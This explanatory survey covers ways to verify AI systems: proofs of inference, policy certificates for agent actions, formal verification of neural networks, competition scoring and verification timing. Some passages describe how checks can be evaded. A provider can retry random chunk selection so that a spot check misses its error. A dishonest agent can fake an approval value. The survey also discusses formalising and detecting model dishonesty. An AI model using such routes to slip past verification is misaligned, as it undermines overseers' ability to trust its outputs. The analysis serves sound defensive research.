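The system in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) leaves out the step that spreads each error. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, into 163 chunks and proved the two at the ends and three others chosen at random. If exactly one of the 161 middle chunks is wrong, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 160 independent checks of the same error. A provider who computes the random choice alone could also retry until the choice misses the error, and Lim and Yong estimate that this would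 take only about one attempt on average. Somebody else therefore has to supply the random numbers after the provider has committed to the run.

### How long these proofs take

Lim and Yong also proved every chunk for the much smaller TinyLlama. The table compares that run with Solberg's measurements of complete proofs.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Proving | Checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
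| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | up to 8 | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | Lim and Yong |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 20.2 s | Solberg |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 18.8 s | Solberg |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 40.2 s | Solberg |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 26.5 s | Solberg |

The TinyLlama proof ran on ordinary processors and Solberg's on one graphics card, so better methods explain only part of the difference between them. Proving 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B takes about 50 times as long as generating the reply with the same whole-number model.

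Other systems make different compromises. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens takes about 104, 222 and 526 seconds for three sizes of GPT-2 on the same kind of processor. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve takes 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24 prompts, each with 1,024 tokens, for Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, unlike Solberg's system, but by default each proof covers only one generated token.

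Proof systems have improved quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites one that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. For the same model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the older system zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce an entire proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM was on a larger model, though part of the speedup comes from faster hardware, and zkLLM also hides the weights.

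### What such a proof shows

A proof of inference shows that somebody carried out a stated computation correctly, but it does not show that the output is true, useful or safe. If the shop's assistant promises a customer a 1,000-euro refund, the provider can prove that the specified model wrote that promise.

In Lim and Yong's first whole-number version of TinyLlama, some intermediate values had too few digits, and the model produced nonsense. A proof that it had calculated this nonsense correctly would still have been valid. After they repaired it, the model agreed with the floating-point version on the most likely next token about 85 per cent of the time. For Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure is 86.3 per cent. Solberg's versions of the two Qwen3 models came within two percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, so many of the differences may be harmless. Only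 tests can show whether they are, because the proof does not refer to the original model.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to avoid the conversion by checking the floating-point computation that providers run. The system samples blocks of the computation and allows for rounding errors. The guarantee is weaker as a result. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, measured by cost, and still pass. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, would change more of the computation than that. Song also states that the proof does not cover whether results from external tools are true.

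### Certificates for an agent's actions

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, June 2026) proposes applying the same mathematics to what agents do. An agent would attach a *certificate of validity* to an important action, proving that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The receiving system would check the certificate and reject the action if the check failed. It would not have to trust the agent, know how the agent works or repeat its calculations.

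Gabbay translates a policy from formal logic into polynomials that are zero when a statement is true and positive when it is false. The statement "a = b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A comparison such as "at most 100" becomes 0 if true and 1 if false.

The shop's refund rule is "the amount is at most 100 euros, or an employee has approved it". The variable v is 1 if an employee has approved the refund and 0 otherwise. The second half of the rule is then (v − 1)², and the whole rule is the product of the two halves. A refund is valid if this product is 0. An unapproved refund of 250 euros gives 1 × 1 = 1, so it is invalid. The same refund with approval gives 1 × 0 = 0, and an unapproved refund of 90 euros gives 0 × 1 = 0, so both are valid. To require that the money goes back to the original card, the shop would add to the product the squared difference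 between the original card's number and the refund card's number.

For a rule this short, the payment software might as well check the facts itself. A certificate becomes useful when the check involves a long calculation or data that the agent must keep private. Private data also create a risk, because the certificate shows only that suitable data exist. If the policy requires only that v = 1, a dishonest agent can supply a 1. To prevent this, the policy would have to require something the agent cannot make up, such as an employee's digital signature.

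Gabbay proves that the translation preserves the meaning of the logic but presents no working system for agents, so nobody has measured how long a certificate for a realistic policy would take to produce or how often agents would fail to produce one for a legitimate action. A valid certificate also would not show that the policy was sensible, and Gabbay leaves open how people should write and audit policies and how they should verify the program that translates them.

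### Why a model's behaviour is different

A few random prompts are not enough to test a language model's behaviour, even though its computation consists of polynomial equations. These equations have a low degree only because the provider commits to every intermediate value. Someone who sees only prompts and replies has to treat the model as a single function of very high degree. If each of 64 layers only squared its input, the degree would be 2^64, and nobody could test the d + 1 points needed to determine a polynomial of degree d. Rounding and lookup tables make the degree far higher.

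Testing a polynomial identity also involves comparing two expressions. For most of a model's behaviour, there is no exact specification to compare the replies with.

Low degree is useful because two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere, so a random point will almost always expose the difference. A language model, however, can answer every message correctly except one, so this method makes it no easier to find the one message in a billion that makes the model reveal another customer's address.

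Researchers might still find another rule that a model's replies follow, and test for it as they do for linearity. Wan and Wang's experiments with combined changes to pictures and questions count against one obvious candidate, which is that a model that can handle two changes to its input separately can also handle them together.

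## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

A network's developers have all its weights, so they can reason about its formula directly. For some networks, they can prove that certain properties hold for infinitely many inputs at once.

The property usually proved is that every input in a given region produces an output in a given safe set. For a photo-sorting network, the region might contain every picture that differs from a given photo of a cat by at most 1/255 in each colour value, and the safe set might contain every output that ranks "cat" first.

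Most of this research concerns networks that use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies ReLU to each sum.

### Bounding a small network

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Suppose y must never exceed 2.5. Random testing can miss violations of this limit. A tester who tries 10,000 random points will typically find a largest value of about 1.9996, which suggests a maximum of 2. But adding a few units to the network could raise y to 5 inside a square only 0.001 wide, and 10,000 random points would miss that square 99.75 per cent of the time.

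The simplest way to get a proof is interval arithmetic. Let a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. Both lie between −2 and 2, so ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question. Interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent, but a reaches 2 only when x2 is 1 and b reaches 2 only when x2 is −1, so they can't both be 2 at once.

*Linear relaxation* keeps it. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1, so

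y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

Here x2 cancels out. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, uses the same two units in a larger network and also arrives at 3. In deeper networks the verifier needs a line below each ReLU as well as one above, because later layers may subtract a unit's value. It then substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. In another of Urban's examples, intervals gave an output range of −4 to 4, and keeping a formula in terms of the inputs narrowed it to −1 to 1.

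If a unit's sum is positive throughout the region, or negative throughout, ReLU is a straight line there and needs no approximation. Only units that can switch between the two cases, called *unstable* units, make the bound imprecise. *Branch and bound* therefore picks an unstable unit, splits the problem at the switch, and bounds each half separately. In the example:

- If a ≤ 0, the first term is 0 and y = ReLU(b) ≤ 2.
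- If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then y = a + b = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
- If a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, then y = a ≤ 2.

So y is at most 2 everywhere, and it reaches 2 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The first case needed no second split because its bound was already low enough. If the safe limit had been 3.5, the linear relaxation would have been enough without splitting.

Some methods listed by Urban can also avoid splitting here by approximating several ReLUs jointly. Since a + b = 2·x1, the sum of a and b never exceeds 2, and a joint method that uses this fact also gets a limit of 2.

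Constraint solving instead looks for a counterexample, here values of x1 and x2 that make y larger than 2.5. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, to do this for ReLU networks. Its solver gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The values of these variables can temporarily violate the ReLU function, and the solver repairs such pairs as it searches. If it has repaired the same pair five times, it splits on that unit.

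Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete, since a bound of 3 doesn't settle whether y can reach 2.5. Branch and bound and constraint solving are complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. All of this assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can invalidate the proofs. Current tools combine these methods. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, uses a graphics card to calculate linear bounds, adjusts the lines to tighten them, and splits the problem into cases where the bounds are still too loose.

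### Why exact answers can take so long

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of such networks is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which someone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the question is whether a counterexample to the property exists, and one can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. As with PSPACE, the complete questions are the hardest in the class.

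Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. Suppose the puzzle is to set variables such as A, B and C to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(B − A − C) then outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.

To keep values such as 0.5 from counting as solutions, the network adds a term for each variable. For A, the term is A − ReLU(2A − 1), which is 0 when A is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output is the sum of all its terms, so it reaches 0 only for a true solution of the puzzle. Proving that the output always stays above 0 therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every such puzzle, and no known method is.

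*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built in much this way from 100 random puzzles with up to 100 variables. The benchmark's author knows in advance which puzzles have solutions, so it also exposes verifiers that give wrong answers.

With n unstable units there are up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. This exponential growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case, but trained networks are often much easier. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10 per cent of the units, the solver could often eliminate all the others.

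The difficulty of a proof depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. Relusplitter, a program that Ladner and colleagues include among the benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it has more unstable units but computes exactly the same function. The same properties hold for the rewritten network, but they are harder to prove.

### From aircraft to image classifiers

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had planned on a table of more than 2 gigabytes that maps sensor readings to advice, and were considering replacing it with 45 small networks that would fit into 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It receives the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification had relied on 1.5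 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad answer between the simulated cases.

The solver proved that the networks never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions. This property applied to 42 networks, and proving it for all of them took just under eight hours in total. Another property, about distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more. For a third property, the solver found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. The researchers said retraining would correct this.

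Proofs also take much longer when they cover a larger region of inputs. For one chosen input, proving that the advice stays the same took 6 seconds when each of its values could vary by 0.01 and about four hours when each could vary by 0.1. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, which requires two copies of the network side by side, but succeeded only with small networks.

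Researchers now try to verify some much larger networks. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values slightly. The transformers in the competition's vision benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they classify about 60 per cent of small photos correctly. Their designers made them shallow and replaced one of the usual operations to make verification easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the same sizes for both benchmarks a year earlier.

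The organisers set these tasks, and a verifier may run out of time on any of them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. A network that generates road scenes and estimates the distance to a vehicle has up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, each within a small range. The small transformers have 3,072 inputs that all vary at once.

Large language models are far outside this range. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that these models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, which is more than a million times as many as the transformers in the vision benchmark. They also note that research has focused on simple feed-forward networks, with few publications on transformers.

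Researchers have made more progress with the kinds of property they can express. Many of the competition's properties go beyond small changes to a picture:

- A drone's controller brings it back to a stable state from anywhere within a given region.
- A safety certificate for a control system holds throughout a bounded set of states, instead of only near chosen examples.
- A network that predicts a database query's size never gives a smaller answer for a larger input.
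- Predicted settings for a power grid break its physical limits by no more than a set tolerance.

In 2026 the competition also introduced a specification language that can relate several networks, or several runs of the same network.

When no simple formula describes a change to the input, researchers sometimes include a second network in the specification to generate the changed inputs. One benchmark attaches a digit classifier to a network that generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier must prove that the classifier is correct for every image the generator can produce within a range. The proof applies to actual slanted digits only to the extent that the generator reproduces them accurately.

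The competition's one language benchmark has a similar limitation. It uses two classifiers, one that detects when users ask whether they are talking to a robot and one for medical questions. For each sentence, the researchers generated variations with the same meaning. A language model converted each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers took the smallest box containing all the lists. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier, a network with about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer throughout the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new wording may fall outside the box and get a different answer.

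### Proved robustness and robustness under attack

Researchers measure robustness more often by attack than by proof. A program searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify a picture, and if it finds none, the picture counts as robust. A better attack might still succeed, so the true share of robust pictures is at most the share counted this way and at least the share proved robust.

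Ladner and colleagues report figures for six image classifiers from which one can calculate both limits for each network. The classifiers' developer had trained them specifically to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures per network. For each picture, it either proved that no permitted change leads to a wrong answer, established that one does, or ran out of time. The table's last column adds the undecided pictures to the proved ones. A perfect attack would give a result between the "proved" column and the last one.

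| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Correct without changes | Proved robust | Undecided | Robust at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
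| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

For changes of up to 8/255, the share of pictures proved robust and the share that would withstand a perfect attack differ by less than 1.4 percentage points. For changes of up to 2/255, the gap is large enough that the wide network could be more robust than the standard one, even though it has fewer proved pictures.

The networks with small gaps are much less accurate. Image classifiers trained only for accuracy get well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 57 per cent for the networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255. Dolcetti and colleagues cite research that also found that training for provable robustness drastically reduces accuracy on unchanged pictures.

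A failed attack can also mislead. One benchmark in the competition contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find with the standard attack, which follows the network's gradient towards a wrong answer. Anyone who relied on that attack could wrongly count these cases as robust.

Each proof covers only a single test picture and slightly altered versions of it. The figure of 35.49 per cent represents 3,549 such proofs. For untested pictures, it is a sample estimate with a margin of error of about one percentage point, and it holds only if the new pictures resemble the tested ones. *Science of Safe AI* adds that limits on the size of a change are an artificial model of failures in practice, which are caused by rain, fog or a deliberately altered scene.

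### Certificates from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* lies between proof and testing. It requires no knowledge of a network's structure, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each input value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

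If the true probability of the most common answer is at least p, and p is above one half, then no change of length less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, and length means ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of input values. A small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was. Cohen and colleagues worked out how the classifier's answers would have to be arranged for a shift to do the most damage. Even in that case, the original answer keeps a majority as long as the shift is shorter than R.

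This theorem is proved mathematically, but p has to be estimated by sampling. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies. By the zero-failure formula, p is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, which gives R = 1.37. With 10,000 copies, the lower bound on p rises to 0.9997 and R rises only to 1.72, so ten times as much computation increases R by a quarter.

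The confidence level here is more trustworthy than in most tests of AI systems because the checker generates all the randomness, as in Freivalds' check of matrix products.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of length 0.5 when colour values run from 0 to 1. If such a change is spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, each one moves by only a third of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The certificate applies to the smoothed system, not the original network, and the smoothed system has to run that network many times for every answer.

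### Shorter proofs through understanding

The methods so far treat a network as a long formula with no particular meaning. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether understanding how a network works makes proofs about it shorter. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read a list of numbers and return the largest. They then proved lower limits on the share of lists each transformer gets right.

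There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them gives a proof with an exact result. For lists of ten numbers, the same method would take about 10^18 runs.

The transformers have a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from the numbers in the list. Roughly, a trained transformer gives larger numbers more weight and copies the number with the most weight to the output. To turn this explanation into a proof, one compares how much weight each possible number gets and how strongly it pushes the output towards itself. For a given largest number and last number, one then fills the rest of the list with the numbers that most favour a wrong answer. If the network is still right, it is right for every list with that maximum and last number. A proof that considers three numbers at a time has on the order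 of 64^3, or 262,144, cases, and the number of cases does not grow exponentially with the length of the list.

Even shorter proofs replace the large tables of weights with a simple pattern and a bound on the remainder. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds on accuracy. They also found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds.

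The main obstacle was noise, meaning small irregularities in the weights that follow no pattern. In an actual run they mostly cancel out. A short proof cannot track each one, so it has to assume the worst case for all of them at once, and the assumed errors add up over several steps. Interval arithmetic loses precision in the same way in the two-ReLU example, where it allows both units to reach 2 at once.

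*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to networks that learn to combine permutations. The resulting proofs took about a third of the time needed to try every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The saving is modest, trying every input is already easy for this task, and the explanation took researchers a lot of work. But such proofs can also help test explanations. The researchers could not get any useful lower limit on accuracy from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests that those explanations had missed something.

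### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, looks for ways to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights. These estimates would not be guaranteed, but they are meant to be more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation.

In the small example, the average of y over random inputs is exactly 2/3. A sample of 10,000 inputs gives this average with a typical error of 0.006. We can also estimate it from the weights. Both a and b have mean 0 and variance 2/3. If we treat them as normally distributed, the average of each ReLU is √(2/3)/√(2π), or about 0.326, so the estimate for y is 0.651, which is off by 0.015. Sampling needs about 1,700 runs to be as accurate, while the estimate takes a few lines of arithmetic. But more sampling keeps reducing the error, whereas the estimate stays off by 0.015 unless somebody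 finds a better approximation.

Sampling is weakest when the behaviour is rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) limited several methods to 65,536 runs each to estimate how often small transformers produce a particular token. They used about four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A token that never appears in 65,536 runs could have any probability in that range.

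Some of the methods fit a probability distribution to the values in the network's last layer and extrapolate to the rare cases where the network would output the token, without sampling any of those cases. Others use *importance sampling*, which picks inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for that choice. Both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate. Knowing the weights therefore helped mainly by showing where to sample.

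ARC has since made the comparison with sampling its explicit goal. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters as a challenge for researchers to explain. If networks this small are still useful test cases, reliable estimates for a large language model are probably a long way off. Even a good estimate would be weaker evidence than a proof, because an approximation that ignores unusual structure in the weights can miss the rare failures people want to find.

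### Can network properties only be tested?

Sifakis argues that the properties of neural networks can only be tested, because nobody can explain how the networks reach their outputs. If so, Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of defects but not their absence would apply to every claim about a network. For traditional systems, by contrast, verification can prove that defects are absent.

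Some properties of a trained neural network can be proved without explaining how the network works. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks for every input in a continuous region, using bounds and case splits that depend only on the weights. A proof for a whole region also avoids the problem of test coverage, which Sifakis considers fundamental because engineers lack criteria for choosing tests of a neural network.

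The claim is much closer to the truth for the systems Sifakis mainly writes about. A self-driving car combines large networks with a changing environment, and nobody has a formula that defines which camera images contain a pedestrian. *Science of Safe AI* also says that formal verification scales badly and often cannot deal with semantic properties, which usually have no such formula. For large language models, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives no reason to expect proofs of even simple robustness properties soon.

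Sifakis's distinction between technical and non-technical systems is more useful than the general claim. In a technical system, such as a chess program or an autopilot with numerical inputs, a mathematical relation defines which outputs are correct. In a non-technical system, such as a language model, people have to interpret the inputs and outputs. The ACAS Xu networks are technical, so their properties can be proved in principle, but computing time is the obstacle. Sifakis cites simulations in which driving software handled a difficult situation but failed in an easier version of it, so passing a worst-case test is little evidence that the software will handle other cases. For a small network with numerical inputs, one could try to prove that success in a difficult situation implies success in easier versions of it, by stating this rule as a property like those for the database networks.

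A faster verifier would not help with honesty. Sifakis proposes a formula for dishonesty: an agent is dishonest if it says p while knowing that p is false, or

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p).

The logic is exact, but a verifier would need definitions of "says" and "knows" in terms of the network's numbers. The same false statement can appear in countless wordings, some ironic or quoted. "Knows" is even harder to define, because a language model has no list of what it knows. Sifakis concludes that such properties can be checked only in agents that keep their knowledge in an explicit, readable form, which current systems don't do. Even then, a proof would show only that the agent's statements agree with its list. The network that writes the statements might still contain information that contradicts the list.

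Researchers could instead train a small network to detect from a model's internal values whether the model treats a statement as false. They would then have a numerical property to prove, which is that the model never asserts a statement when the detector's score is above some threshold. A verifier might be able to prove this for a small enough model. But the proof would be about the detector's score, and only experiments could show how well that score matches what the model knows.

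## How is the speed of verification measured?

Computing time limits what people can prove about a trained network, so most papers on verifiers report how long their proofs took. These times are hard to compare because "verification time" can mean several kinds of work. For example, a shop's payment software might check each refund in two milliseconds, using a rule that an engineer spent two weeks writing and proving. Someone could truthfully quote either number as the time to verify a refund.

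### What the clock covers

At least five kinds of work can go by that name:

| Work | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | people begin to state what the system must do | someone has confirmed that the formal statement means what they intended |
| Finding the proof | the verifier receives the formal model and the specification | it reports "proved", a counterexample or "unknown", or runs out of time |
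| Checking a finished proof | the proof checker receives the proof | it accepts or rejects the proof |
| Re-proving after a change | a component, a model or a rule changes | every affected proof holds again |
| Checking one action | the agent requests an action | the agent framework allows or blocks it |

Researchers rarely time the writing of specifications. A language model can draft one in seconds, but somebody then has to check that it is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language. The syntax was valid in 96.1 per cent of the translations, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the time spent finding wrong drafts still counts as part of the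 time needed to write a specification.

The search for a proof is the easiest part to time. AgentProof, a program in the same survey that checks an agent's workflow before deployment, takes less than a second on workflows with up to 5,000 steps and decisions. Proofs about networks can take much longer. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the leading network verifier, left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness tasks undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The undecided tasks took about 832 hours in total.

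Checking a finished proof is usually faster than finding it. One of Solberg's proofs of inference, for example, took about five times as long to produce as to check. Network verifiers often return only a verdict, so anyone who doubts it has to run a second verifier.

The time needed to re-prove a system after a change depends on how much of the old proof still holds. With contracts between components, replacing one component requires redoing only that component's proof. Retraining a network normally changes all its weights, so the verifier has to start again, which would mean another 60,000 tasks for the image classifiers above. Rewriting a network without changing its behaviour can also make verification slower, and Relusplitter's developers allow verifiers three times as long for the networks it produces.

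For checks on single actions, Dantas and colleagues cite AgentSpec, which takes milliseconds per rule, so the total time grows with the number of rules. If each rule took 3 milliseconds, 200 rules would add 0.6 seconds to every action and 30 seconds to a task of 50 actions.

### The competition for network verifiers

The main shared measure is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run all the verifiers themselves. They call one question about one network an *instance* and group related instances into benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, a regular track of 24 benchmarks (3,373 instances) and an extended track of six more (245 instances). Participants vote on which benchmarks go into the regular track.

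Each team chooses one of three rented Amazon servers that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two each have a graphics card and fewer processors. Ten of the 13 teams chose the server with the newer card.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance. The limits within a benchmark should add up to at most six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this. A verifier had 20 seconds for each sentence classification and 116 seconds for each question about the ACAS Xu networks. Some of the ACAS Xu questions originally took days to answer. The organisers also measure each tool's startup time, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and adjust the limits accordingly.

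A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown" or a timeout. It loses 150 points for a wrong verdict, so one error cancels out 15 correct answers. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the results. These are some of the results from the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400:

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples |
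|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner solved about 94 per cent of the instances, but that figure depends heavily on who chose them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. For three of these, the team removed cases that a basic version of its own method could prove. Other benchmarks contain many easy cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries one standard attack and then calculates bounds without splitting cases, solved 46 per cent of all instances.

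Vibecheck came a close second. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The competition does not count development time or the time teams spend tuning their tools to the benchmarks.

The score is also a poor measure of how strong a guarantee is. For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers count 204 of them as solved, although they are closer to test results than to proofs.

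The penalty for errors may also be weaker than it looks. A late bug made Agate's counterexamples invalid, and a penalty of 150 points for each of its 955 errors should have left it far below zero. Its score of 0 suggests that a benchmark score can't be negative. If so, a tool that already does badly on a benchmark loses nothing by making further errors there.

To account for rounding, the organisers also accept counterexamples that violate the property only if the output is allowed an error of up to 0.0001. Such a counterexample earns full points but cannot refute another tool's proof, so two tools can give opposite answers to the same question and both score 10.

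### Instances solved or average time?

The competition rewards speed only through its time limits. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers dropped the bonus for faster answers in 2025. With a limit of 100 seconds, a tool that needs one second now earns the same score as one that needs 99.

Researchers often compare speed using a *penalised average* of running times, which counts each unsolved instance as a multiple of the time limit: two in PAR2 and ten in PAR10. Suppose two tools try 100 instances with a limit of 100 seconds. The first solves 90 of them in 60 seconds each, and the second solves 80 in one second each. The first tool averages 74 seconds under PAR2 and 154 under PAR10, while the second averages 40.8 and 200.8, so the choice of multiple changes which tool ranks as faster.

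| Measure | First tool | Second tool | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances solved | 90 | 80 | first |
| PAR2 | 74 s | 40.8 s | second |
| PAR10 | 154 s | 200.8 s | first |

The ranking depends on how bad it is to get no answer, which can't be determined from the times. An engineer who checks every small change to a network may prefer the second tool, while someone preparing a final safety case may prefer the first. The ranking also depends on the time limit, because with 50 seconds per instance the first tool would solve nothing.

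Penalised averages often depend mainly on the unsolved cases. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 robustness tasks timed out at 1,000 seconds. These timeouts alone would bring the PAR2 average to about 100 seconds, even if α,β-CROWN had solved all the other tasks instantly. Leaving unsolved cases out of the average is worse, because a tool could then improve its result by leaving every difficult case unsolved.

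The weight of each instance can also change a ranking. In 2026, Bright solved 57 more instances than NNV but finished two places lower. Bright entered 11 benchmarks and averaged 91 points, while NNV entered 19 and averaged about 60. Every benchmark counts equally, so a correct answer in the smallest, which has 12 instances, can be worth 90 times as much as one in the largest, which has 1,080. For the 2025 edition, Kaulen and colleagues tried another scoring method, and the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions.

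### How time grows with size

The work in Spera's closure check grows linearly with the number of capabilities, case splitting in a network verifier can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units, and the number of tests for every group of three tools grows roughly with the cube of the number of tools. In the table, n stands for each of these numbers. The closure check has two rules per capability and three preconditions per rule, which makes 7n steps.

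| n | Steps in the closure check | Cases to split, at worst | Tests of every group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 20 | 140 | about 1 million | 1,140 |
| 50 | 350 | about 10^15 | 19,600 |
| 100 | 700 | about 10^30 | 161,700 |

One timing on a small system predicts little about how long verification takes on a larger one. If a check takes 15 milliseconds on a system of size n = 10 and its time grows in proportion to n, it takes 0.15 seconds at n = 100. If the time instead doubles each time n increases by one, it takes about 6 × 10^17 years. Timings at several sizes would show which growth rate is closer to the truth.

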